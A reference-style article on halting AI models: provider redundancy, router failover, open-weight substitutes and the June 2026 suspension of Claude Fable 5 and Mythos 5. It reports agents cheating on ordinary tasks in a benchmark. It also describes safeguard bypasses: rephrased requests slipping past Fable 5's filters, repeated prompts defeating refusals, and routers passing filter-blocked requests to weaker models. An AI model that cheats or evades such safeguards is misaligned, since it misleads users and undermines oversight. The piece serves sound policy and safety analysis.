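# Redundancy across AI providers and the ability to halt a dangerous model

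## What halting a model means, and the two effects of having several providers

Halting an AI model means stopping people from using it or stopping its developer from building it further. The reason may be a defect, an attack, a legal order, or a danger noticed only after release. A suspension temporarily removes access. A recall withdraws a released model because something is wrong with it, whether or not it later returns. A pause stops training, internal use or release, at one company or at several together.

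In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, to switch off two of its most capable models for every customer. Few of those customers had to stop using AI. Anthropic's other models kept running, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, and rivals such as OpenAI and Google sell models that do much of the same work. Engineers call this kind of spare capacity redundancy, and they normally want as much of it as they can afford. Its value is less obvious when a model is halted, because having alternatives makes the halt less disruptive for users but also less effective.

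### Who can stop a model

Training a model produces a very large file of numbers, the model's parameters. Anyone with that file and enough computers can run the model. Most leading developers keep the file private and sell access through their own apps or through an API, which lets other companies' software use the model. They also let cloud hosts offer the model. Google's Vertex AI, for instance, offers Anthropic's models alongside Google's own. Other companies build products on these models, such as coding assistants and customer-service desks, and the people using them may not know which model is answering.

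Each company in this chain can stop a different part of the model's use. The developer can cut off all the access it controls, a host can remove the model from its own platform, and an application company can remove it from one product. Hosts also apply their own controls. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of controls on running models, found that Google has its own procedures for granting and revoking access to certain Anthropic models. Google also screens images sent to Anthropic's models for suspected child abuse material, separately from Anthropic's filters.

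In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) notes that stopping an activity at one point may leave it running elsewhere. Perez also had two language models from different laboratories sort some 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents retained, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, what was missing was mostly the legal authority to act for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly the technical means for physical harms and for agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves). An effective halt needs both the authority and the means, held by one party or by parties that cooperate.

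A model is hard to halt if the people running it do not cooperate. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and restricting models in use, and found none adequate against a state that runs a model on its own machines. Someone who retrains a model can also remove the refusals its developer trained into it, although a host can still close that person's account. Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, cannot withdraw copies already downloaded.

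### The grades of halt

Shutting a model down completely is the most extreme of a range of responses. The range comes from a toolkit that researchers published in 2023 for developers who discover after release that a model is dangerous. The researchers based it on incident response in cybersecurity and sorted the options into five categories. Ansari's survey of Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google shows how much of the toolkit now exists as ordinary commercial features.

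| Grade | Options in the 2023 toolkit | Counterparts at large providers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on some users | Block certain people or groups; keep access only for an approved list | Identified accounts, access tiers, revocable permissions |
| Limits on amount | Cap prompts, calls, users or applications | Rate limits: at Anthropic, 50 requests a minute on the lowest paid tier and 4,000 on a high one |
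| Limits on abilities | Filter outputs, shorten the model's working memory, forbid customers to retrain it | Filters on what goes into and comes out of the model |
| Limits on purposes | Ban high-stakes uses; restrict the outside tools a model can call | Usage policies; rules on what an agent may do |
| Shutdown | Remove the model from the market, cut the power, delete it, or bar its return until an independent review | Suspension or termination of customers; retirement of old versions with notice |

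The last row is the least developed. The procedures in Ansari's survey mostly deal with customers who break the rules and old versions that a company retires on a schedule, which differs from withdrawing a current model from everyone in one evening. Company safety policies do mention this kind of withdrawal. One provider's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), allows for "full market removal or deletion of the model" as a last resort. The reviewers criticized the policy for not specifying what would trigger a removal or a pause in development.

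A developer can combine these grades. In one example from the 2023 toolkit, a developer finds that somebody is using its model to design a dangerous pathogen. It keeps the newest model running for an approved list of safety-critical customers and moves everyone else back to the previous generation until it has a fix. The customers it moves back stay with the same company, so some substitution (the movement of users and tasks from a halted model to others) can take place inside the provider that ordered the halt.

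### Cheaper to order, and weaker

The 2023 researchers expected models to become harder to halt over time. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, when hardly anything depended on either. But switching off a model that is built into thousands of other products breaks those products, and in some industries people could die as a result. Customers, shareholders and possibly regulators will therefore press the developer to keep it running.

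Redundancy eases that pressure. If another supplier can take over a service quickly, cheaply and fully, halting the model causes less disruption, and an executive or official has less reason to hesitate. The handover is rarely complete, though. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a study of the users who campaigned to keep OpenAI's GPT-4o, points out that people develop habits and expectations around a particular model, and that these may not carry over to another that nominally does the same job.

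But the users who switch providers after a halt include the ones it was meant to stop. A fraudster who wrote phishing emails with one model can write them with another. To the extent that this happens, the halt moves the harm to another provider without ending it.

Whether that counts as failure depends on what the halt was for. Leverage is what someone can achieve by halting a model or threatening to, and it comes in two kinds. Leverage over the danger means less harm in the world. With leverage over the developer, a halt gets the company to change its behaviour, for example by repairing a safeguard or accepting an inspection it had refused. Easy switching between providers reduces leverage over the danger but may well increase leverage over the developer. A company whose customers can leave within minutes starts losing revenue to its rivals at once, whereas many of a monopolist's customers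 would have to wait.

The prospect of customers switching easily also makes a developer less willing to halt its own model. The 2023 researchers worried that a cautious firm would lose money and reputation while a less cautious one picked up its customers. Easy switching can therefore help a regulator put pressure on a company, but it can also hurt a company that wants to halt a dangerous model voluntarily. The size of either effect is unclear, partly because software that can switch providers in a minute can switch back just as quickly once the halt ends.

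### Model-specific and shared danger

How much danger remains after halting a model depends first on where the danger comes from. A model-specific danger comes from a trait of one model, such as a tendency to act against instructions, and ends when that model stops. A shared danger comes from an ability that several models have, so halting any one of them doesn't end it.

Models differ widely in how they behave. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by an AI security company, includes the share of runs in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among models released in November 2026, that share was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, and open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were also near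 the bottom of the ranking, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results. The effect of a halt on cheating therefore depends heavily on which model is halted and which one replaces it. Gemini 4 Hydrogen's rate is about 23 times GPT-6.2 Astra's, so switching between them would greatly reduce or increase the cheating users encounter, depending on the direction.

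Skill at breaking into computer networks looks much more like a shared danger. In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December two OpenAI models had beaten a harder simulation, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, in every completed run. Halting the Anthropic model in April would have removed the only system known to have passed the first test. By December, halting it would have left in use two other models that had passed a harder one. A danger that starts in one model can thus become shared by several before people agree on what to do about it.

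The institute, however, tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, while the public uses them with safeguards on. Two models with the same dangerous ability can have safeguards of very different strength. In Gray Swan's test of attempts to extract help with chemical weapons, a single attempt had a 1.4% chance of succeeding against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Gemini 4 Neon. Halting the model with weaker safeguards could therefore do some good even where many models have the same underlying ability.

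### A small model of the trade-off

Some arithmetic makes the two effects easier to compare. It is this reference's own illustration, and the inputs are invented.

Share of harm removed = 1 − (share of harmful use that moves × relative danger of the substitute)

Share of value lost = 1 − (share of ordinary use that moves × relative usefulness of the substitute)

When a model is halted, each use of it either moves to a substitute or stops. "Relative danger" is the harm that a given use does on the substitute divided by the harm it did on the halted model. "Relative usefulness" is the same ratio for the good that ordinary users get.

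To approximate a danger shared across providers, suppose that 80% of all use, harmful and ordinary alike, moves to substitutes that are 0.9 times as dangerous and 0.9 times as useful as the halted model. Then 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so 72% of both the harm and the value continues elsewhere. The halt removes the remaining 28% of each.

If the substitutes are only 0.05 times as dangerous and everything else stays the same, the harm that continues is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 of the original. The halt therefore removes 96% of the harm, while society still loses 28% of the value. Because the danger here is almost entirely specific to the halted model, redundancy is close to a pure gain.

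With no substitutes at all, nothing moves. The halt removes 100% of the harm and destroys 100% of the value.

In both the example with equally bad substitutes and the example with none, halting the model removes the same percentage of harm as of value. In either case, then, someone should want the model halted only if they think it does more harm than good. Equally bad substitutes reduce the effect of halting the model, but they don't change whether to halt it. That decision changes only when substitutes replace different shares of the model's harm and value, as nearly harmless substitutes do.

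A substitute can also be more dangerous than the halted model. If 80% of harmful use moves to a substitute that is 1.25 times as dangerous, the halt has no benefit (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), and if the substitute is any worse, the halt adds to the harm. Gray Swan's cheating rates differ by much more than a factor of 1.25. Cheating rates don't measure harm, so they shouldn't be put directly into the formula, but a substitute worse than the original is a realistic case.

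The examples assume that 80% of both harmful and ordinary use moves to another model, which probably makes a halt look more effective than it would be. A criminal with a strong motive may switch sooner than an office whose software and habits fit one model. If 95% of harmful use and 80% of ordinary use moves, and substitutes are again 0.9 times as effective, the halt removes only 14.5% of the harm and still loses 28% of the value. However, an attacker who has spent weeks finding a way around one model's safeguards may have to start again on the next. Which effect is larger will vary with the kind of misuse.

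The formulas don't account for time. In the first hour of a halt, few people have switched to another provider, and an attack in progress may collapse. After a month, most people who want a substitute have found one. A short halt during an emergency can therefore remove nearly all of the harm in the critical hours, even where a permanent halt would remove little. Delaying a halt also gives rival developers time to match the ability that caused the alarm.

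The formulas also assume that the substitute is available, but it may not be. In a common-mode failure, a single cause disables both the main system and its backup, such as an outage at a cloud host that runs both models. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make the general point in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that when institutions depend on shared models or infrastructure, their failures may become correlated.

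A legal order can also be a common cause. If the danger is shared, the reason for halting one model applies to its substitutes, and an authority that reasons consistently will halt them too. The smaller loss, 28% of the value, then becomes the larger one. Anthropic made a similar argument in June 2026, saying that the ability behind the government's order was widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that applying the same standard across the industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

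## How users move between models: routers, failover and open-weight copies

We assumed above that 80% of a halted model's use moves to substitutes, but the real share depends a good deal on the software that connects applications to models. Many applications use a router, which sends each request to one of several models through a single connection. If the router has a backup model configured, it switches automatically within seconds. If an application connects directly to one developer's API, someone has to change the code, test it and perhaps sign a new contract.

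### What happens when a model stops answering

OpenRouter is a company that sells access to hundreds of models through one connection. An application can use one of Anthropic's Claude models and keep a smaller OpenAI model as its backup, as in the sample code in *OpenRouter Reliability & Automatic Failover*.

The switch relies on a common interface. AI developers format requests and replies differently, and the router translates between them, so the application only has to specify a model. Some routers also let an operator put several deployments behind one public model name, so the application uses the same name whichever deployment responds. DeltaLLM's *Routing & Failover*, the manual for a small open-source router, explains how to set this up.

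The router must also detect when a provider has failed. OpenRouter tracks providers' response times, error rates and availability in real time and uses this data to route requests. Envoy AI Gateway, free software that companies run themselves, uses passive health checks, which monitor how a provider handles real requests instead of sending test requests. The first few requests after a halt therefore fail, which triggers the switch to another provider.

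A single error may be temporary, so a retry rule sets how many times the router tries a provider again before moving to the next entry on an ordered list of backups. OpenRouter works down the list from the top, and if every entry fails, the application receives the last error.

None of these steps depends on why the model stopped. Requests fail whether a developer has withdrawn the model because it is dangerous or a data centre has lost power, and in both cases the router sends the traffic elsewhere. This keeps essential services running, such as a hospital's booking system, as well as harmful ones, such as a fraudster's script.

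OpenRouter has two layers of failover. The first, which is on by default, moves requests between hosts of the same model. So if one cloud host removes a model on safety grounds, OpenRouter's customers may get it from another host without noticing. The second moves requests to a different model, but only for customers who have listed backups. If the developer withdraws its model from every host, those customers' requests go to a backup, while other customers get errors until they specify a different model.

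OpenRouter's failover guide also lists refusals by content filters as a common reason for requests to fail, along with outages, rate limits and inputs that are too long. If a user has listed backup models, the router can therefore pass a request that one model's filters blocked to a model with weaker filters, which in effect bypasses a halt on that one request.

### What does not carry over

A router can deliver a request to a backup model in seconds, but the backup may do the job badly. Companies write long sets of standing instructions for their models and adjust the wording by trial and error until one model behaves as they want. The same wording can make another model long-winded or too cautious.

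Agents are harder to move between models than chatbots. An agent calls tools, such as a search engine or a payment system. A router can translate the format of those calls, but models differ in when they call a tool and what they do after it returns an error. If the switch happens during a long task, the backup model has to continue from a transcript of another model's work, usually without the private reasoning behind it.

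Some of these failures produce no error message. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a report by Firefox maker Mozilla, cites a test in which models had to find several facts in an input of a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%. An application that feeds whole archives to its model could switch from Gemini to DeepSeek, pass every health check and start giving wrong answers. Health checks measure speed and errors, so a company also has to test the quality of each backup's answers on the company's own tasks, and test again when the main model or the backup changes.

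The backup is often a weaker model. In OpenRouter's sample code, for example, the main model is Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the backup is GPT-5.4 mini. On a capabilities index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 152.6 and GPT-5.4 mini scores 148.7. The 3.9-point gap is a little under half the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It may not matter for summarizing reports, but it could matter a lot for writing software.

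Contracts can prevent a customer from switching providers even when the switch is technically possible. According to Mozilla, the standard package from providers of closed models includes security audits, terms that satisfy US health-privacy law and a promise not to retain customers' data. A clinic that has agreed such terms with one provider can't send patient records to another just because its router connects to it.

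Failover also requires spare capacity. Suppose a company sends 2,000 requests a minute to its main provider and keeps a rarely used account with a backup provider whose rate limits resemble Anthropic's. On the lowest paid tier, that account could handle 50 requests a minute, or 2.5% of the traffic.

An ordinary outage plan also assumes that demand at other providers is normal. If a leading model were halted, thousands of customers would turn to the same few rivals in the same hour. Retries would add to the load, since an application that retries three times before moving on sends four requests instead of one. The rivals would probably protect their existing customers and turn some new ones away.

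Few of these obstacles would slow a phishing gang. It has no data agreement to renegotiate, doesn't have to give a regulator test results, and may need only a few requests a minute.

### How readily customers switch

The largest public study of switching is *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), from OpenRouter itself and the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. By 2025 the platform offered over 300 models from more than 60 providers. The researchers had data such as the time, model and number of tokens for each request, but could not see what people wrote.

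The researchers grouped each model's users by the month they started and counted how many were active in later months. Most groups shrank quickly. The groups that kept the most users, those who began using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, still had about 40% of their members in the fifth month. Users who started later left sooner, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick never had a group that stayed. The researchers' explanation is that users stay with the first model that solves a hard problem for them because they build their software and habits around that model.

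Some users also came back. Among people who started using DeepSeek's R1 model in April 2025, activity fell at first, then rose again around the third month. The researchers think these users tried alternatives and found them worse. If so, a halted model might regain part of its traffic once it returns.

The 40% retention figure describes what customers do while every model is available. A halt would force all of a model's users to move, including those who would never have left by choice and who probably lose the most by moving. The figures also track individual models, so a customer who upgrades from one Claude model to the next would seem to count as a departure, even though Anthropic has kept that customer.

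Prices are another hint that the models are imperfect substitutes. Aubakirova and colleagues compared models on the platform and found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. Many customers paid several times the price of a cheaper model, presumably because they thought the cheaper one couldn't do their work.

In late 2025, open-weight models handled about a third of OpenRouter's tokens. *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* (2026), which compiles OpenRouter's daily figures for ten leading laboratories, shows the open-weight share rising from 40% in March 2026 to 60% in mid-June. Mozilla, citing OpenRouter's rankings, reports that eight of the ten most used models in August had open weights, and that Chinese companies built seven of them. A snapshot by the investor Tunguz in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* puts the open-weight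 share at 69.1% of the tokens that could be classified.

The reversal within three months was mostly due to growth. The number of tokens rose for closed models too, but much more slowly, so many of the new open-weight tokens must have come from new use rather than from customers abandoning a closed model.

Token counts are also a poor measure of what customers would lose. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026), an analysis of the router's weekly data, notes that premium vendors' tokens cost 10 to 30 times as much as others. If closed models had 40% of the tokens at ten times the price, they would account for about 87% of spending.

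OpenRouter's customers are also unusually mobile. They chose a service whose main attraction is easy switching, and they are the people most likely to have a list of backups ready. The *State of AI* study does not cover large companies' direct contracts, models people run on their own machines or companies' closed internal systems. Even Tunguz, who is enthusiastic about open models, says they are still only a fraction of all AI use. The router's figures are best read as an upper bound on how easily the whole market would move.

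A survey of some 1,400 developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, which wasn't limited to router users, found that 50% used both open and closed models, 29% only open ones and 21% only closed ones. The survey didn't count suppliers, so the first group could include developers who rely on only one, such as those who use Google's Gemini together with its open-weight Gemma. Still, 79% of the developers used open models, which would remain available if any closed model were halted.

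Having used a model does not mean a developer has it ready to take over from another. Developers in Mozilla's survey got open models into production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. When asked about obstacles, 27% named computing costs, 26% named security, privacy or compliance, and 24% named maintenance. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, so it had no motive to exaggerate these problems.

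None of this is enough to estimate what share of use would move to other models after a forced halt. A small application with a tested backup could move close to 100% of its use within a minute, while a bank with only one approved model could move almost none for weeks.

### Open-weight models, which nobody can recall

An authority that worries about substitution could try to halt the substitutes as well, but no developer can switch off an open-weight model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, notes that a developer that releases a model's parameters also can no longer watch for misuse across all copies, ban users or repair safeguards everywhere. The model's trained refusals remain, but AISI's testers got past them without retraining. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, they repeated the request a few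 times.

This permanence is an advantage for some users. A business that runs its own copy doesn't have to worry that a provider will change or retire the model, and halting a closed model can't interrupt its work.

Authorities and companies still have some influence, because the strongest open-weight models are too big for most people to run. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American one in December 2026, has about 1.1 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up some 550 gigabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Most users therefore depend on a company that hosts the model, and that company can delist it. Routers can drop it from their menus. The sites that distribute the files can take them down, which makes new copies harder to find. Cloud companies can prohibit customers in their terms from running the model on rented machines, and close the accounts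 of those they catch.

Serving a model to millions of people is the easiest use to stop, because it takes data centres, paying customers and a public address, all of which a court or regulator can find. Delisting would therefore be most effective against harms that require large-scale use, such as a scam that holds a million conversations at once.

Closing commercial hosts to an attacker would do much less if the attacker needs only a few successful runs rather than many. A report of 29 October 2026 in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the organisation's research, describes how Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 used Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working one-click attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. A group with a saved copy of the model and a few rented or stolen machines could afford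 that even if every commercial host were closed to it.

Delisting also leads law-abiding companies to stop using the model when their host drops it, while the people with the strongest reasons to keep a private copy keep using it. In the earlier formulas, this means the halt removes a larger share of the model's value than of its harm.

A model's size limits who can run it, but this protection also fades over time. In Mozilla's comparison of what different hardware can run, the best model for a single server scored ten points below the top model on a widely used index of AI ability, and the best for a single graphics chip scored 23 points below. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the performance of the best AI within a year or less. A dangerous ability that now needs a data centre may therefore run on consumer hardware a year later.

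Governments have so far acted mainly on closed models. Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 but decided against it, according to Mozilla. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that a voluntary White House framework provides for cyber-risk reviews of certain closed models but does not yet cover open ones. An American order could still bind American hosts, whoever built the model, but it could not reach copies on machines in other countries.

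### How long open-weight models take to catch up

Halting a closed model can therefore keep an ability out of general reach only until an open-weight model has it too. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest estimate of that delay, dated 3 December 2026. It compares open-weight models' scores on a general index with the dates when a publicly available closed model first reached the same level. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

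The lag seems to be longer for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an Epoch AI index of cyber ability and found that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The main estimates from 2026 compare as follows.

| Source | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General ability, average since January | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
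| AISI, July | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July | Long simulated attacks on a network | Just under 7 months |
| Mozilla, September | Length of the tasks a model can complete | About 4.4 months |
| Barry, October | Cyber ability | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December | General ability | 93 days; 177 for the best US model |

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones vary partly because of definitions. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch AI counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of statistical re-runs. Requiring a strictly higher score increased the estimated lag from four months to six.

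The choice of benchmarks matters at least as much. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared models on 17 benchmarks and estimated that open models lag closed ones by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Epoch AI has seen the same pattern and suspects that developers of open-weight models tune them harder to the public tests. Closed laboratories also keep some of their best models unreleased. For both reasons, the true gap is probably wider than the headline figures. The unreleased models matter less for a halt, though, because the public can't use them.

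The most time a halt can gain is the lag on the day a comparable open-weight model comes out, minus the time the closed model has already been available. Claude Fable 5.1 reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score at the beginning of September, and Moonshot published Kimi's parameters 64 days later, on 4 November. (The 93 days in Raschka's estimate include the month after that release.) Halting the Claude model on its first day could have kept that level of general ability out of open circulation for 64 days at most. Halting it a month later would have gained about 34 days.

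If open-weight models take six and a half months to match a closed model's ability, as in hacking, halting the closed model two months after release would gain four and a half months. The gain could be smaller, because a rival's closed model may match the ability much sooner. It could also be larger if open-weight developers train their models partly on the answers of closed ones, a technique called distillation, because cutting off a leading closed model could then slow them down.

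The average time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones can mislead when an ability improves suddenly. AISI found that this lag in cyber ability had shrunk from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025, but warned that the finding did not predict how soon open-weight models would match the jump that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

Commentators disagree about whether a few months are worth having. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, published in June, the cybersecurity columnist Uren (2026) saw the progress of open models as a sign that AI's hacking skills could no longer be reserved for well-intentioned users. The think tank ORF Middle East goes further, arguing that American limits on access have moved the frontier to Chinese open-weight laboratories without reducing attacks.

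That overstates how capable open-weight models had become. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it came out in June, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged it still "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. Chinese laboratories lead in open-weight releases, but on every estimate in the table, open models are still catching up with closed ones. Uren may well be right about the eventual outcome, since a restriction can't be permanent if open models lag by only months.

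AISI treats the lag as preparation time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have an equivalent without safeguards. Switching a closed model off for everyone wastes some of that time, because defenders lose access along with attackers while developers of open-weight models keep working. If other models will soon pose the same danger, there is a good case for the milder halt, which keeps the model running for an approved list of users.

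## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its most capable models at the time, on the US government's order. Two weeks later, the government let a list of approved users access one of them again. Customers could use other models throughout, so the episode offers some evidence of how the availability of substitutes affects a halt.

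### From release to return

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model and differ in their safeguards. Anthropic released both on Tuesday 9 June. The general public got Fable 5, which had classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that appear to seek or give help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for using AI to defend software.

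Anthropic was already on bad terms with Washington. In February President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its models. According to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), the company had refused to let the Pentagon use them for "any lawful purpose" because it wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. On 2 June Trump signed a milder order on AI in general, which set up a voluntary scheme in which developers could show the government a new model up to 30 days before release.

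Researchers at Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way to phrase requests that got past some of Fable 5's filters. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, says the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Anthropic said on the day of the order that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. A senior White House official, quoted by IAPP, called the order "a last resort after begging them for hours".

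The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and News Times published Bloomberg's report as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Under the order, Anthropic needed a licence to give any "foreign person" access to either model and faced criminal and civil penalties for doing so without one.

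Export law defines a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, wherever they are. Blocking internet addresses outside the country would not have been enough, because Anthropic would still have breached the order by serving German students in Boston or Canadian engineers in Seattle. Some of its own employees were also foreign nationals. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Lutnick had not asked for a worldwide shutdown, but Anthropic saw no other way to comply, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

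Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials the following Monday. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 back for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list "at any time". *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) says the list had over 100 organisations, all US companies or federal agencies. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own apps and API on 1 July, with cloud hosts to follow.

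Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. That makes sense if officials cared mainly about who was using the model, and so worried less about a vetted power company with Mythos 5 than about an anonymous member of the public with Fable 5.

### The legal basis and the dispute over it

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for something it could previously export freely. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. It had never used one to cut off access to an AI model.

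Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies the two provisions that Lutnick cited. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets Commerce require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

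Commerce can rely on these provisions only if giving someone access to a model counts as exporting it. A person who uses Fable 5 sends text to Anthropic's computers and gets text back, while the model's parameters stay where they are. Commerce had told companies in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring such use under export controls, which suggests its members thought Commerce lacked the power.

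The government would likely answer that access lets rivals copy a model by distillation, and so arguably gives away part of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* rejects this argument by analogy with ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes recover a finished program's source code with much effort, yet the regulations do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner inside the United States as an export.

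*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests another route, which is to treat individual answers from a model as exports. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helped someone build a tool for cyberattacks might qualify. But Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole and did not identify which controlled items their answers would help to build.

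The order's reach is also hard to reconcile with its legal basis. The rule on military intelligence applies to a list of countries, but the order covered every foreign person, including British and Canadian users. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but says a worldwide requirement on that ground is unprecedented.

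Rozenshtein, a law professor, called the authority "plausible" on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter. The lawyers who had its text were more doubtful. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the order as the result of the government's own risk assessment. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also confirmed that no other department had reviewed it, and said that such letters did not require a review. Members of both parties objected to making policy this way. The AI Kill Switch Act, a later bill, is one attempt to put shutdown powers into statute.

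Export rules exempt software that is already widely disseminated. The Harvard essay raises the possibility that this exemption covers even Fable 5, and it would apply far more clearly to a model that anyone can download. The government's tool was therefore weaker against the open-weight models that might replace a closed American model than against the closed model itself.

### Whether other models could do the same

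Anthropic mainly argued that the bypass had unlocked no special capability. In its tests, several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. All the models it tested, at least eight including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one exploit demonstration.

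If that is right, halting Fable 5 removed almost none of the danger that Amazon's researchers had demonstrated, because anyone looking for those flaws could have used GPT-5.5 or a downloaded copy of Kimi K2.7 that same evening.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, though. The vulnerabilities were also minor and already known, and a model that can find known flaws may be much worse at finding new ones.

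The government's case rested on the risk that more might get through Fable 5's safeguards. Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model, and only its safeguards kept the public from using those abilities. An official who had just learned of one gap in the filters could reasonably wonder how many more there were, and finding out would have taken longer than an afternoon.

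Officials had most reason to fear a universal jailbreak, a bypass that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour. Nobody had found one for Fable 5 by the time it returned, although Anthropic thinks someone probably will eventually. The company also reports that CAISI, the government's testing centre, examined the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. By the end of June the evidence supported Anthropic's view of this particular bypass, but it had been much less complete on 12 June.

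In terms of the earlier arithmetic, the substitutes' relative danger was close to 1 for what Amazon had found and lower for what the government feared, though how much lower is unclear. Krikorian's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* cites AISI tests in which GPT-5.5 completed a simulated network attack in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview completed it in three. Ten attempts are too few to tell the two models apart, and Mythos 5 is newer than Mythos Preview.

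After Fable 5 came back, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, on which it had worked with its Glasswing partners. The scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical) and has four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort it takes to turn the bypass into a working attack.
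- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

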